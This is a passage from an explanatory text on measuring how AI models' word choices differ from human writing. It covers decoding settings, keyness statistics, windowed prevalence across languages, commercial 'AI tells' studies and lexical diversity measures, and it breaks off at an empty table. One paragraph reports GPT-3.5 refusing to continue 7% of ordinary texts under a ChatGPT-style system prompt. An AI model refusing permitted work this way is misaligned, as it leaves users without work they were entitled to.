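A model can learn exactly how often people use each word and still produce skewed text. Suppose people fill the blank in "these results ___ the need for" with "show" 55% of the time and "highlight" 45%, and the model has learned these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so the model writes "show" every time. It uses "show" about 1.8 times as often as people do and never uses "highlight".

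Low temperatures have a milder version of the same effect. For two words with probabilities *p* and *q*, temperature *T* changes the odds between them from *p*/*q* to (*p*/*q*)^(1/*T*). The odds of "show" against "highlight" start at 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22. At *T* = 0.5 they become 1.22², or 1.49, so "show" takes 60% of the positions. At *T* = 0.1 they are about 7.4, and "show" takes 88%. In a context where "highlight" is slightly more probable, lowering the temperature increases its share instead. The effect over a whole corpus therefore depends on how often each word is slightly more probable than the other.

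Greedy decoding also tends to produce loops. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that once the model has chosen a probable word, the new context can make it more likely to choose that word again. Such a loop can dominate the counts for a whole collection.

Truncation, which removes unlikely words altogether, has two common forms. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for" had four likely next words, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. With *p* = 0.9, top-*p* sampling keeps the first three, which add up to 0.92. The fourth, "that", can no longer be chosen, and the other three become about 9% more frequent.

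Truncation removes words that are improbable in their context, which includes many rare words but not all. "Borealis" is rare in English but very likely after "aurora", so truncation would keep it. A rare adjective with ten more common alternatives is much more likely to be removed, because it is seldom among the top candidates in any context.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checked how often truncation would have ruled out the token the writer chose. Top-*k* sampling would have ruled out 18% of the tokens with *k* = 10 and 8% with *k* = 50. In a separate test with older GPT-2 models, *k* = 50 would have ruled out 24% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but under 3% of those in function words, such as "of" and "the".

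Their results also suggest that much of this loss comes from decoding rather than from what the models learned. With *p* = 0.9, the discarded tokens held about 8% of the models' probability on average, and people had chosen one of them about 9% of the time. The models therefore gave improbable tokens roughly the right total probability, and truncation removed them. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a matching total does not prove that the probabilities of individual words are right.

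Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured how decoding settings affect the vocabulary of generated text. They took 2,000 human texts and their prompts, and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write its own versions under 37 decoding settings. One of their measures, MTLD, is roughly the number of words it takes for the ratio of distinct words to total words to fall below 0.72. A higher value means a more varied vocabulary.

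| Text | MTLD |
|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 28.2 |
| Model, temperature 0.7 | 38.5 |
| Model, temperature 0.9 | 70.2 |
| Model, temperature 1.0 | 121.4 |
| Model, temperature 1.1 | 684.8 |
| Model, top-*k* with *k* = 50 | 75.7 |
| Model, top-*p* with *p* = 0.9 | 69.8 |
| Model, top-*p* with *p* = 0.95 | 83.7 |

The same model therefore has a poorer vocabulary than people at temperature 0.9 and a richer one at 1.0. A paper that reported only one of these settings could reach either conclusion, depending on which it chose. The higher temperatures produced nonsense, so the very high value at 1.1 does not indicate good writing.

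Decoding doesn't explain every lack of variety, though. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared people's word associations with those of three models. People gave about 38 different first responses per cue word on average. At temperature 1, a Mistral model gave 14.5, a Llama model 6.8 and a Qwen model 1.4. Raising the temperature to 2 brought Mistral to 33.8 and Llama to 27.5, but Qwen only to 2.6. Qwen's probabilities were so concentrated on one answer that even a high temperature hardly spread them out.

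*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a Llama model trained for diversity with one that lacked this training. The ordinary model's stories were less diverse at temperature 1.2 than the trained model's were at 0.8. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is useful for studying causes, because any skew that remains must come from the model's probabilities or from the prompt. The product's normal settings are better for describing what users see.

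### Length and position

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a formula for how the length of a text affects the chance that a word occurs in it. If the word makes up a share *p* of running words and words are drawn independently, the probability that a text of *M* words doesn't contain it is (1 − *p*)^*M*.

The TOEFL essays show how much this can matter. A word that people and models both use 1,000 times per million words (*p* = 0.001) would occur in 24% of texts with 273 words, the human average, and in 37% of texts with 466 words, the models' average. Its document prevalence would be about one and a half times as high in the model essays, even though the rate is the same. The formula is only an approximation because words in real text are not independent; for example, a writer who has used "autonomous" once will probably use it again. Cutting all texts into windows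 of equal length removes the effect of length without the formula.

Rates per million words avoid this effect but still depend on which part of a text is counted. If 1,000-word essays each contain "in conclusion" once, near the end, the phrase has a rate of 1,000 per million in whole essays and 2,000 per million in their second halves. If a researcher compares second halves written by a model with whole human essays, the model will seem to use the phrase twice as often as people do, even if it writes exactly as they do.

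Comparing a continuation with the rest of the same human text largely solves this, as long as both cover the same stretch, which is hard to arrange. Milička and colleagues asked for at least 5,000 words but limited the output of newer models to about 3,500. GPT-4 averaged about 630 words per text at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 2,700 at temperature 0, calculated by dividing their word totals by the 500 samples. A 630-word text has probably reached a conclusion, while one that hit the limit breaks off. The human samples are excerpts, so many of them probably stop before the author's ending too.

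A simple remedy is to compare the first 500 words of each continuation with words 501 to 1,000 of the human text. This discards a lot of material, and a model may still end its continuation early, but early endings are easy to find and count.

### Cleaning both sides

Chatbots often surround the requested text with other material. A continuation may begin with "Certainly!" and an announcement of what follows, or end with a question to the user. Milička and colleagues found the sequence "what is your opinion" 46 times per million words in the Czech half of their collection. Removing such phrases makes sense in a study of how models write news articles, but not in a study of what users receive. Milička and colleagues removed the opening announcements from their cleaned texts and also published the raw versions.

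The human texts need cleaning too, especially if they serve as prompts. The most frequent four-word sequence in GPT-4o's Czech texts roughly meant "24 continuation from p.", which looks like part of a newspaper page reference. The model may have copied it from the human text it was continuing. Deleting page references only from the human texts used for comparison would make such references look like a feature of the model's writing.

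Lists and formatting cause subtler errors. Many assistants use Markdown, which marks bold type with asterisks and list items with hyphens. A program may count those hyphens as dashes, or read ten list items without full stops as one long sentence. Headings consist mostly of nouns, so they can raise the noun count. It is best to process model and human texts by the same rules, for example by converting all formatting to plain text and excluding headings and lists from counts of grammar. The share of texts with lists is worth reporting separately, since frequent use of lists is itself a way model text can differ from human writing.

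Refusals can change the mix of topics in the model's texts. When Milička and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's system prompt, GPT-3.5 refused to continue 7% of the English texts. With a plain instruction to continue, the same model at the same temperature refused almost none. The refused texts are unlikely to be a random sample. If they are more violent than the rest and their human counterparts stay in the comparison, the model will seem to avoid words such as "kill" even if it uses them normally in the texts it does continue. Removing the human counterpart of every refused text prevents this, and the refusal rate can be reported separately. Sometimes a model wrote a safer story instead of refusing, and Milička and colleagues kept those texts because the substitution is part of the model's behaviour.

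### Varying the prompt and recording the settings

Collecting one answer to each of a hundred prompts gives much stronger evidence than collecting a hundred answers to one prompt. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and often an outline, and under greedy decoding they may be almost identical. A word that suits the topic will therefore look like one the model uses often on any topic. The wording of the instruction also matters, because a model may repeat words from it, and a single adjective may change the output. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that a second set of prompts produced more variation between registers, though still less than in human texts.

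Few studies test how the prompt affects their results. Toney, Bode and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the humanness of machine-generated and human-authored text*, reviewed 17 papers and noted that most did not explore this. Of the 44 studies in a larger survey, Terčon and Dobrovoljc's *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), only 9 used more than one prompt, and 3 did not state the prompt. Many published findings about how models write may therefore apply only to the prompt used.

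The product name "ChatGPT" does not identify a model, because ChatGPT has run on many models, yet one study in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey gave only that name. Milička and colleagues recorded each model's exact identifier, the date, the temperature, the system prompt and the complete response from the company's server. They also tried to make the runs repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, but only OpenAI offered this option. Such records matter because companies withdraw their models. The first version of GPT-3 was gone before Milička and colleagues could sample it, and they think it is probably lost for good.

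Researchers should record the software's default settings as well as the settings they chose. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that the software they used to generate text could apply its own truncation in addition to the rule they were studying. A run labelled "temperature 1" may therefore still have excluded improbable words, and a researcher who doesn't know this could mistake the effect of this truncation for something the model learned.

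## Measuring which words a model prefers

Matched collections of human and model texts share thousands of words, and nearly all of these words will differ at least slightly in frequency. To decide which ones the model prefers, a researcher has to rank them, and different formulas put different words at the top.

Suppose there are one million words of human text and one million words of model text. Word A occurs 2 times in the human text and 40 times in the model text. Word B occurs 5,000 times in the human text and 6,000 times in the model text. Only one of these four measures ranks A first:

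| Measure | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 20 | 1.2 |
| Rate difference, per million words | 38 | 1,000 |
| Log-likelihood | 42 | 91 |
| Log-odds with an informative prior (z-score) | 4.0 | 6.8 |

### Ratios and differences

If a word occurs *a* times in *M* words of model text and *b* times in *H* words of human text, then

rate ratio = (*a* ÷ *M*) ÷ (*b* ÷ *H*)

rate difference = (*a* ÷ *M* − *b* ÷ *H*) × 1,000,000

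The ratio does not reflect the amount of evidence. It is 20 for 40 occurrences against 2, and also for 40,000 against 2,000. Ratios based on small counts are unstable, as the first section showed, so rare words tend to fill the top of a list ranked by ratio. Ranking by difference puts very common words at the top instead.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, showed both problems in speeches about abortion in the US Senate. When they ranked words by the difference between the parties' rates, the most Democratic word was "to" and the most Republican was "the". When they ranked by ratio, obscure words such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy" came near the top. The odds of a Republican using "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which fits the parties' positions, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4.

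Researchers often delete a list of function words before ranking words by difference, to keep them from filling the top of the list. Monroe and colleagues object that function words rank high because they are frequent, so deleting them only makes room for other frequent words, such as "Senate". Deletion also removes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. In The Economist's study of model text, it would have removed "and", the most overused word.

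### Log-likelihood

Log-likelihood measures how strongly the counts contradict the assumption that people and the model use a word at the same rate. Under that assumption, the occurrences should divide between the collections in proportion to their size. The expected count in the model text is *E*ₘ = *M*(*a* + *b*) ÷ (*M* + *H*), and the expected count in the human text is *E*ₕ = *H*(*a* + *b*) ÷ (*M* + *H*). With ln for the natural logarithm,

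log-likelihood = 2 × [*a* ln(*a* ÷ *E*ₘ) + *b* ln(*b* ÷ *E*ₕ)]

Word A occurs 42 times in all, so each collection should have 21 occurrences. The result is 2 × [40 ln(40 ÷ 21) + 2 ln(2 ÷ 21)], or about 42. Word B should have 5,500 occurrences in each collection, and the same calculation gives about 91. The full formula also includes all the other words in the collections, but this would add only about 0.5 to the result for B. Sketch Engine, a program for searching corpora, applies the full formula to pairs of words.

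B comes first because its 1,000 extra occurrences are stronger evidence of a difference than A's 38, even though the difference is proportionally much smaller. The formula doesn't show which collection has the higher rate, so a researcher has to check that separately.

The statistic also grows with the size of the collections. If a word occurs 505,000 times in 100 million words of model text and 500,000 times in 100 million words of human writing, its log-likelihood is about 25, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Yet the model uses the word only 1% more often than people do, which no reader would notice. Log-likelihood therefore helps to decide whether a difference in the counts could be due to sampling, but the ratio or the difference is still needed to show how large it is.

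*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) recommended likelihood-ratio tests because much of the work on text relied on approximations that fail for rare events, which make up a large part of real text. The statistic remained controversial, according to Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*. Moore compared it with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of the observed split directly. For word A, Fisher's test puts the chance of so uneven a split at about 4 in 10 billion, while the log-likelihood approximation puts it at about 1 in 10 billion. Both lead to the same conclusion here, but the choice can matter for words that occur only a handful of times.

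### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues wanted a ranking that neither very rare nor very common words would dominate, so they added a prior, which is imaginary text with ordinary word frequencies, to both collections. The prior makes the two collections more alike, so a word needs a lot of real evidence to stand out.

Let the imaginary text contain *α*₀ words. If a word makes up a share *p* of ordinary text, its imaginary count is *α* = *α*₀*p*. The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by the occurrences of all other words, and the measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

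*δ* = ln[(*a* + *α*) ÷ (*M* + *α*₀ − *a* − *α*)] − ln[(*b* + *α*) ÷ (*H* + *α*₀ − *b* − *α*)]

The uncertainty of *δ* depends mainly on the counts of the word itself. Its variance is approximately

*σ*² = 1 ÷ (*a* + *α*) + 1 ÷ (*b* + *α*)

Dividing *δ* by *σ* gives a z-score. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level when the researcher tests only one word.

Suppose the prior in the example is one million words long, with each word at its average rate in the two collections. It adds 21 occurrences of A and 5,500 of B to each side. The counts for A become 61 and 23, so its ratio shrinks from 20 to 2.7, and its z-score is 4.0. The counts for B become 11,500 and 10,500, and its z-score is 6.8. A word that occurs five times in the model text and never in the human text would have an infinite ratio but a z-score of only 1.5.

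In the Senate speeches, using the prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" with "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" among the twenty most Republican words. A study of model text could take the ordinary word frequencies from a large corpus in the same register. Researchers choose the length of the prior and should report it, because a longer prior pulls all the ratios closer to 1.

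### Counting texts instead of occurrences

All four measures count 40 occurrences as 40 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each million words consists of 2,000 texts of 500 words, and all 40 uses of A in the model text fall in two texts, perhaps stories whose main character has that unusual name. The two human uses are also in two texts. A then occurs in 0.1% of texts on each side, so its document prevalence is identical, although its rate ratio is still 20 and its log-likelihood 42. The name "Deborah", mentioned in the first section, stood out in Llama 3's text for a similar reason.

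Document prevalence can hide most of the difference in how often humans and models use a common word. If occurrences are independent, word B will appear in about 92% of the human texts and 95% of the model texts. Measuring prevalence in shorter stretches of text solves this. In windows of 12 words, B will appear in 5.8% of the human windows and 7.0% of the model windows, a ratio of 1.19, which is close to the ratio of the rates.

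Prevalence doesn't measure how often a model repeats a word within a window. If each window is a whole essay, "crucial" has the same prevalence for a model that writes it five times in every essay as for one that writes it once. Comparing prevalence with the rate per million words reveals this repetition.

### Windowed prevalence in 34 languages

The main example of this approach is *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, published in May 2026. Juzek sampled up to 100,000 sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 news and split each near the middle. GPT-4.1-mini continued the first half using greedy decoding, and the original second half served as the human text. Juzek recorded which lemmas occurred in a 12-token window of each continuation, where a token is roughly a word. This gave about 1.2 million tokens per language each for the human and model text.

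If *c* of *N* windows contain a word, its prevalence is *c* ÷ *N*. For many words *c* is zero in the human text, and the ratio then requires division by zero. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by adding half a window with the word and half a window without it:

smoothed prevalence = (*c* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1)

The log prevalence ratio is the natural logarithm of the model's smoothed prevalence divided by the human one. It is 0 when they are equal and positive when the model uses the word more. Taking the logarithm makes overuse and underuse symmetrical, so a word that is three times as common and one that is a third as common get 1.1 and −1.1. Juzek ranked only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and required each to occur in at least 20 model windows. Six of the ten highest-ranked English words show how the measure behaves:

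| Lemma | Human windows | Model windows | Log prevalence ratio | Ratio without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 6.74 | 843 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 5.75 | 314 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 4.78 | 119 |
| conservationist | 0 | 31 | 4.14 | 63 |
| streamlin[e] | 0 | 27 | 4.01 | 55 |
| introspective | 0 | 24 | 3.89 | 49 |

The share of windows containing "emphasize" was 5.2 percentage points higher for the model than for the human writers. For "additionally", the difference in prevalence was only 0.4 points. The evidence for "emphasize" is also stronger, because thousands of continuations contain the word.

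Models overuse words with similar meanings in many languages. Among the 200 most overused words in each language's list, Juzek found verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. Because each list came from separate news texts in its own language, a peculiarity of the English news sample cannot explain the pattern. Juzek suggests that multilingual training in which English is prominent may carry preferences from English into other languages.

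Juzek also tracked the model's top 20 words in each language in published news, an approach related to the excess-vocabulary method described earlier. For comparison, he tracked 20 baseline words per language that the model and human writers used about equally often. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the frequency of the top words rose by 15.1% on average across languages, while that of the baseline words fell by 4.5%. The change was higher for the top words than for the baseline words in 28 of the 34 languages. When each baseline word was matched to a top word of the same part of speech, the baseline fell by 2.5%.

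This is reasonable evidence that the words the model prefers became more common for a reason that did not affect other words. It is weaker evidence about any one language. The changes were statistically significant in all 34 languages, but Juzek notes that this is probably partly due to the large samples, and eight of the changes were decreases. The average also depends on how many words the list includes. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the rise was 9.9%.

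Juzek's checks show which choices affect the ranking most. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The English results were:

| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | 0.96 |
| Window of 35 tokens instead of 12 | 0.98 |
| System prompt removed | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku instead of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.85 |
| Gemini instead of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 |

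For the 200 words found in the most model windows, raising the temperature from 0 to as much as 0.7 also made little difference, with correlations of at least 0.976. The choice of model mattered far more. A list of words that GPT-4.1-mini overuses is a poor guide to Gemini's vocabulary, so calling them "AI words" is misleading.

### Zero counts and false preferences

Seven of the top ten English words had a human count of zero, so their exact ratios depend on the 0.5 that smoothing adds to the count. If a single human window had contained "additionally", its ratio would have fallen from 843 to 281, but the evidence that the model overuses the word would be just as strong. The ratio is therefore best read as "hundreds of times", alongside the raw counts.

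Another way to handle zero counts is to treat the ratio as infinite, but this ranks every word that only the model used above all others, even words it used only twice. Dropping these words removes those that only the model used by chance, but also cases such as "additionally", which may be the clearest examples of overuse. Monroe and colleagues found that both choices produced odd lists of political words, and that adding a half to each count still left obscure words at the top. Their informative prior is better for ranking because it adds more to the counts of common words than to those of rare ones.

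A zero can also come from the experiment's design. The human continuations in Juzek's study are the second halves of single sentences, where "additionally" rarely fits. But a model can finish the sentence and start another within the 12 tokens, so some of the difference may come from where sentences begin. Comparing only words at the start of a sentence would show how much of the difference remains.

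Spelling is another possible cause. Four of the ten words are verbs ending in "-ize": "emphasize", "revolutionize", "revitalize" and "personalize". If some of the human writers used British spelling, their "-ise" verbs would count as different words, but this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for "emphasize".

Tagger errors can split a word in the same way. The list included "streamlin" because the software had cut the final "e" from "streamline". If it did this to only some forms of the verb, the word's count would be split between two entries, and either might fall below the minimum of 20. The list also contains the verb "captivated", which should have been reduced to the lemma "captivate". Reading a sample of sentences for each high-ranking word catches most of these errors. Sampling from both collections helps, because a tagger may make different mistakes on human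 and model text.

Topic words are harder to recognize. "Conservationist" could reflect style if the model often introduces unnamed experts, or topic if it tends to turn stories about land and animals towards conservation. Matched prompts reduce topic differences, but the two continuations can still differ in topic. A word is more likely to reflect style if the writer could have expressed the same content with another word. "Emphasize" could replace "say" or "stress" in a story about almost anything, but "conservationist" has few substitutes. Overuse across many unrelated prompts also suggests that a word reflects style.

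Comparing model text with paraphrases, as described in an earlier section, also holds the topic roughly constant. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) used this method and found that the most advanced models overuse rare word sequences relative to paraphrases. An unusual choice of topics is therefore less likely to explain the overuse.

### Phrases

A model's habits often involve several words. A list of single words might miss "this matters", because both words are ordinary. Researchers therefore also count n-grams (sequences of *n* words) and patterns with gaps, such as "why ___ matters". All the measures above work for phrases too, with the number of positions where the phrase could occur replacing the number of words.

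There are far more possible phrases than words, and most are rare, so extreme ratios are more common for phrases than for single words. Overlapping phrases also inflate the list. A model that often writes "it is important to note that" will overuse "important to note", "to note that" and several other fragments, and a program may report each as a separate finding. Merging phrases that nearly always occur together gives a more realistic count.

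A model can also seem to prefer a phrase when it only prefers one of the words in it. If a model uses "crucial" ten times as often as people do, it will probably use "crucial role" about ten times as often too, even if it has no particular preference for the phrase. The phrase deserves its own entry only if its ratio is clearly higher than the word's.

### The most extreme of thousands of words

The highest ratios on a list are usually too high, even when the tagging is perfect. A word reaches the top partly because the model overuses it and partly because the human sample happened to contain few examples of it. Another human sample would underrepresent different words.

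Suppose 10,000 words each have a true rate of 10 per million in both human and model text, so the model prefers none of them. A researcher counts how often each word occurs in one million words of human text and one million words of model text. A typical word might occur 9 times in the human text and 12 times in the model text. If the occurrences are independent, chance alone will make about 24 of the 10,000 words appear at least five times as often in the model text, and a table of these 24 would look like strong evidence that the model has a distinctive vocabulary.

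The remedy is to choose the words using one half of the data and measure them in the other. In another million words of each kind of text, the same 24 words will occur about 240 times in total. Their combined ratio will be close to 1 because the chance differences that put them on the list won't repeat.

For words that the model does overuse, the second half gives a smaller but more accurate ratio. Suppose a word occurs 30 times in the first half of the model text and twice in the first half of the human text, a ratio of 15. In the second half the counts are 27 and 6, so the ratio to report is 4.5. Combining the halves gives 57 against 8, a ratio of 7.1, which is still inflated because it includes the counts that led the researcher to choose the word.

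The split has to keep each text whole and put all texts from the same prompt in the same half. If parts of the same story end up in both halves, a character's name will be overused in both, and the check will seem to confirm that the model prefers that name. A human text and its matched model text are also best kept in the same half. Splitting the data makes each estimate less precise, but the researcher can swap the halves and repeat the procedure to see whether the result holds.

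Setting a minimum count does not solve the problem. Monroe and colleagues discuss a published list of the baby names that best indicate educated parents, limited to names that occurred at least ten times. They suspect that most of the listed names barely met that minimum, because the rarest words that qualify still have the most extreme values. Juzek's English list shows a similar pattern. Words had to occur in at least 20 model windows to qualify, and five of the top ten occurred in 24 to 44 windows.

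Juzek also reran the ranking with a minimum human count, which excludes words with a human count of zero. The average rise in published news was then between 10.2% and 13.8%, compared with 15.1% originally, so the finding that such words became more common does not depend on the most fragile ratios. The news counts also come from a far larger body of text than the sample Juzek used to choose the words, so they test that finding much as a held-out half would, but they do not test the ratios themselves. The correlation of 0.96 between random seeds covers about 3,900 words and does not show that the ratios of the top ten would stay as high.

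### The word habits of current models

The largest recent comparison of word habits comes from Graphite, a search-engine optimization firm, which helps web pages rank higher in search results (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). *AI Tells* (Druck, September 2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. The models worked from summaries of the human articles, according to Sizov's Ukrainian report on the study (2026). They all received the same prompt, which neither asked them to imitate people nor told them to avoid known habits (Franzen, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, 2026).

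Graphite calls a word, phrase or pattern a "tell" if it occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones, subject to minimum frequencies. For three of the newest models in the September study, the most striking results were:

| Model | Feature | Compared with human articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | em dashes | 88% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | corrective framing, such as "rather than" and "not just" | 12 times as frequent |
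| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | em dashes | similar |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | "less X, more Y" comparisons | 82 times as frequent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | intensifiers, such as "absolutely" and "highly" | 13 times as frequent |

The figure for corrective framing, a multiple of 12, is more reliable than many of the larger ones on the page because it combines several common expressions. It also has some outside support, since The Economist's journalists found that ChatGPT and Claude used constructions such as "not X but Y" more often per 1,000 sentences than human writers did. But the multiple of 12 applies to web articles. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of a closely related device, in which a writer makes a statement and then replaces it with a stronger one. The study found early signs that models overuse the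 device in some genres and underuse it in others.

The em-dash results also depend on the human texts used for comparison. Compared with Graphite's web articles, Claude Opus 5 uses em dashes at about the human rate, but The Economist found that Claude used more of them than human writers. The disagreement could come from different versions of Claude or from different human texts. Both found that the newest versions of ChatGPT use far fewer em dashes than people do.

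The description on Graphite's page mentions more than 7,000 tells for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while its main findings give nearly 13,000 for the whole study. The totals seem to differ because the first covers three models and the second covers nine. The larger total must count a term shared by several models only once, because the lists for four models alone add up to more than 13,000: about 3,700 tells for Astra and, according to Franzen, 3,746 for Claude Opus 4, 3,059 for Opus 4.6 and 2,666 for Opus 5. Overlapping phrases can qualify individually, so neither total counts separate habits. Both totals would also change if the threshold were three times the human rate instead of two.

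In *'This Matters'*, Dellinger (2026) advises readers to be skeptical of the study because Graphite is a marketing company. Its business gives it a reason to publish striking numbers, but Graphite released its articles and its list of tells, so other researchers can count the tells again. They could, for example, use half of the topics to choose the tells and then count them in the other half.

Such a check would probably confirm that the models overuse most of these terms, but it might lower the largest ratios. In Graphite's published comparison, each term appears in at least 250 articles from one of the collections, which is too many for chance to explain a twofold difference in rate. But if the collections are of similar length, a term that appears in 250 model articles at 100 times the human rate may have occurred only two or three times in the human articles. One more human occurrence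 would lower its ratio by a quarter or more.

Graphite leaves out of this comparison any term the human writers never used, even if a model uses it often, because its ratio would be infinite. The same rule would have removed seven of Juzek's ten English words, including "additionally", but smoothing would have kept them.

Many habits change from one version of a model to the next. The phrase "in addition" is 14 times as common in articles by GPT-5.6 Sol, the version before Astra, as in Astra's, whereas "need not" is 17 times as common in Astra's. Only 45% of the tells Graphite found in the two models appear in both. Earlier OpenAI models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, overused "goblin".

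The 1 October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers. Druck suspects that developers deliberately remove the best-known habits, but Franzen points out that the analysis does not show which training decisions caused the changes.

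The number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548, while the overall difference between Claude's word frequencies and those of the human articles fell by 19%. This can happen because common words strongly influence an overall comparison of frequencies, and most of the tells are probably much rarer. A model can therefore use "the" and "and" at rates closer to people's while still overusing thousands of phrases. By contrast, Astra's overall difference from human writing was 8% larger than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra used a set of well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than the human writers did.

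## Measuring variety and repetition

Whether model text appears more or less varied than human writing can depend on how much text is measured at once. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* measured how often a text repeats words over a short stretch, and found a more varied vocabulary in essays by four versions of ChatGPT than in essays by 240 people. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted the distinct words in two collections of eight million words each, and found 46,260 in the model text and 122,758 in the human text.

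### The type-token ratio

The simplest measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the number of running words. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words among five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text grows, because the writer keeps reusing words such as "the" and "of" while new words become rarer. Massaro's texts show how large this effect is:

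| Text | Running words | Distinct words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir generated by ChatGPT | 31,147 | 2,316 | 0.074 |
| Opening of *The Education of Henry Adams* | 31,002 | 4,666 | 0.151 |
| Model texts, many prompts and models | 8,000,005 | 46,260 | 0.006 |
| Human texts | 8,000,010 | 122,758 | 0.015 |

This ratio can only be compared between texts of similar length. The ChatGPT memoir's ratio is about five times that of the large human collection, but the collection is more than 250 times as long.

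Smaller differences in length matter too. The human essays in the ChatGPT study averaged 273 words and 131 distinct lemmas, a ratio of 0.48. Those by ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 468 words and 213 lemmas, a ratio of 0.46. By this ratio, ChatGPT-3.5 looks slightly less varied than people, but its essays are 70% longer, and it scores as more varied on a measure that allows for length.

### MATTR and MTLD

The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, slides a window of fixed length through the text one word at a time, calculates the ratio in each window and averages the results. Take "the cat saw the dog and the dog ran" and a window of five words:

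| Window | Distinct words |
|---|---|
| the cat saw the dog | 4 |
| cat saw the dog and | 5 |
| saw the dog and the | 4 |
| the dog and the dog | 3 |
| dog and the dog ran | 4 |

The average is 4 distinct words out of 5, so MATTR is 0.80. The ordinary ratio for the whole sentence is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

The ChatGPT study counted distinct lemmas in windows of 50 words. The human essays averaged 38.5 per window and the model essays 43.0, with averages for individual models ranging from 41.3 for ChatGPT-3.5 to 45.0 for o4-mini. The study divided its human writers into eight groups by education and by whether English was their first language. The groups' averages all fell between 38.3 and 38.7, so even the smallest difference between a model and the human average was several times larger than any difference between the groups.

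MATTR misses repetition over distances longer than its window. If the example sentence appears twice in a row, the ordinary ratio halves to 0.33, but MATTR rises slightly, to 0.81. An essay that repeats the same sentences on every page can therefore get a high MATTR.

Yves Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, points out that a word's effect on the score depends on its position. In the example, the first "the" falls in only one window and the first "dog" in all five. Bestgen considers MATTR excellent for following changes in variety through a long text but questionable as a score for the whole text. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring lexical diversity in texts*, found that measures which reduce all texts to the same length remove the effect of length, but that the results then depend on the length chosen. A MATTR score should therefore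 come with its window size.

The other common correction is the measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, which we used in an earlier section to compare decoding settings. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (McCarthy and Jarvis, 2010) tested it against older measures. A program reads the text word by word, updating the type-token ratio. When the ratio falls to 0.72, the program counts one completed stretch and starts again from the next word. MTLD is the number of words in the text divided by the number of stretches.

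Most texts end partway through a stretch. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied MTLD to 28 million chapters of fan fiction, describes how to count the remainder as a fraction. The fraction is 0 if the ratio is still 1 and approaches 1 as the ratio nears 0.72. Suppose a 400-word text has five complete stretches, and the ratio in the remainder has reached 0.86, halfway from 1 to 0.72. The total is 5.5 stretches, and MTLD is 400 ÷ 5.5, or about 73. The program then repeats the calculation backward from the end of the text and averages the two results. *PSI-Bench* (2026) notes that MTLD is unstable for very short texts and applies it only to texts of at least 100 words.

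### When the measures disagree

Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, tested whether online news became less varied after AI assistants became common. They removed function words and compared about 33,000 articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. They also compared two halves of each year's articles with each other, which gives a human-human baseline (see the first section). Besides MATTR and MTLD, they used the Maas index, which corrects the type-token ratio with logarithms and is lower for more varied texts.

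| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Difference between halves of the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
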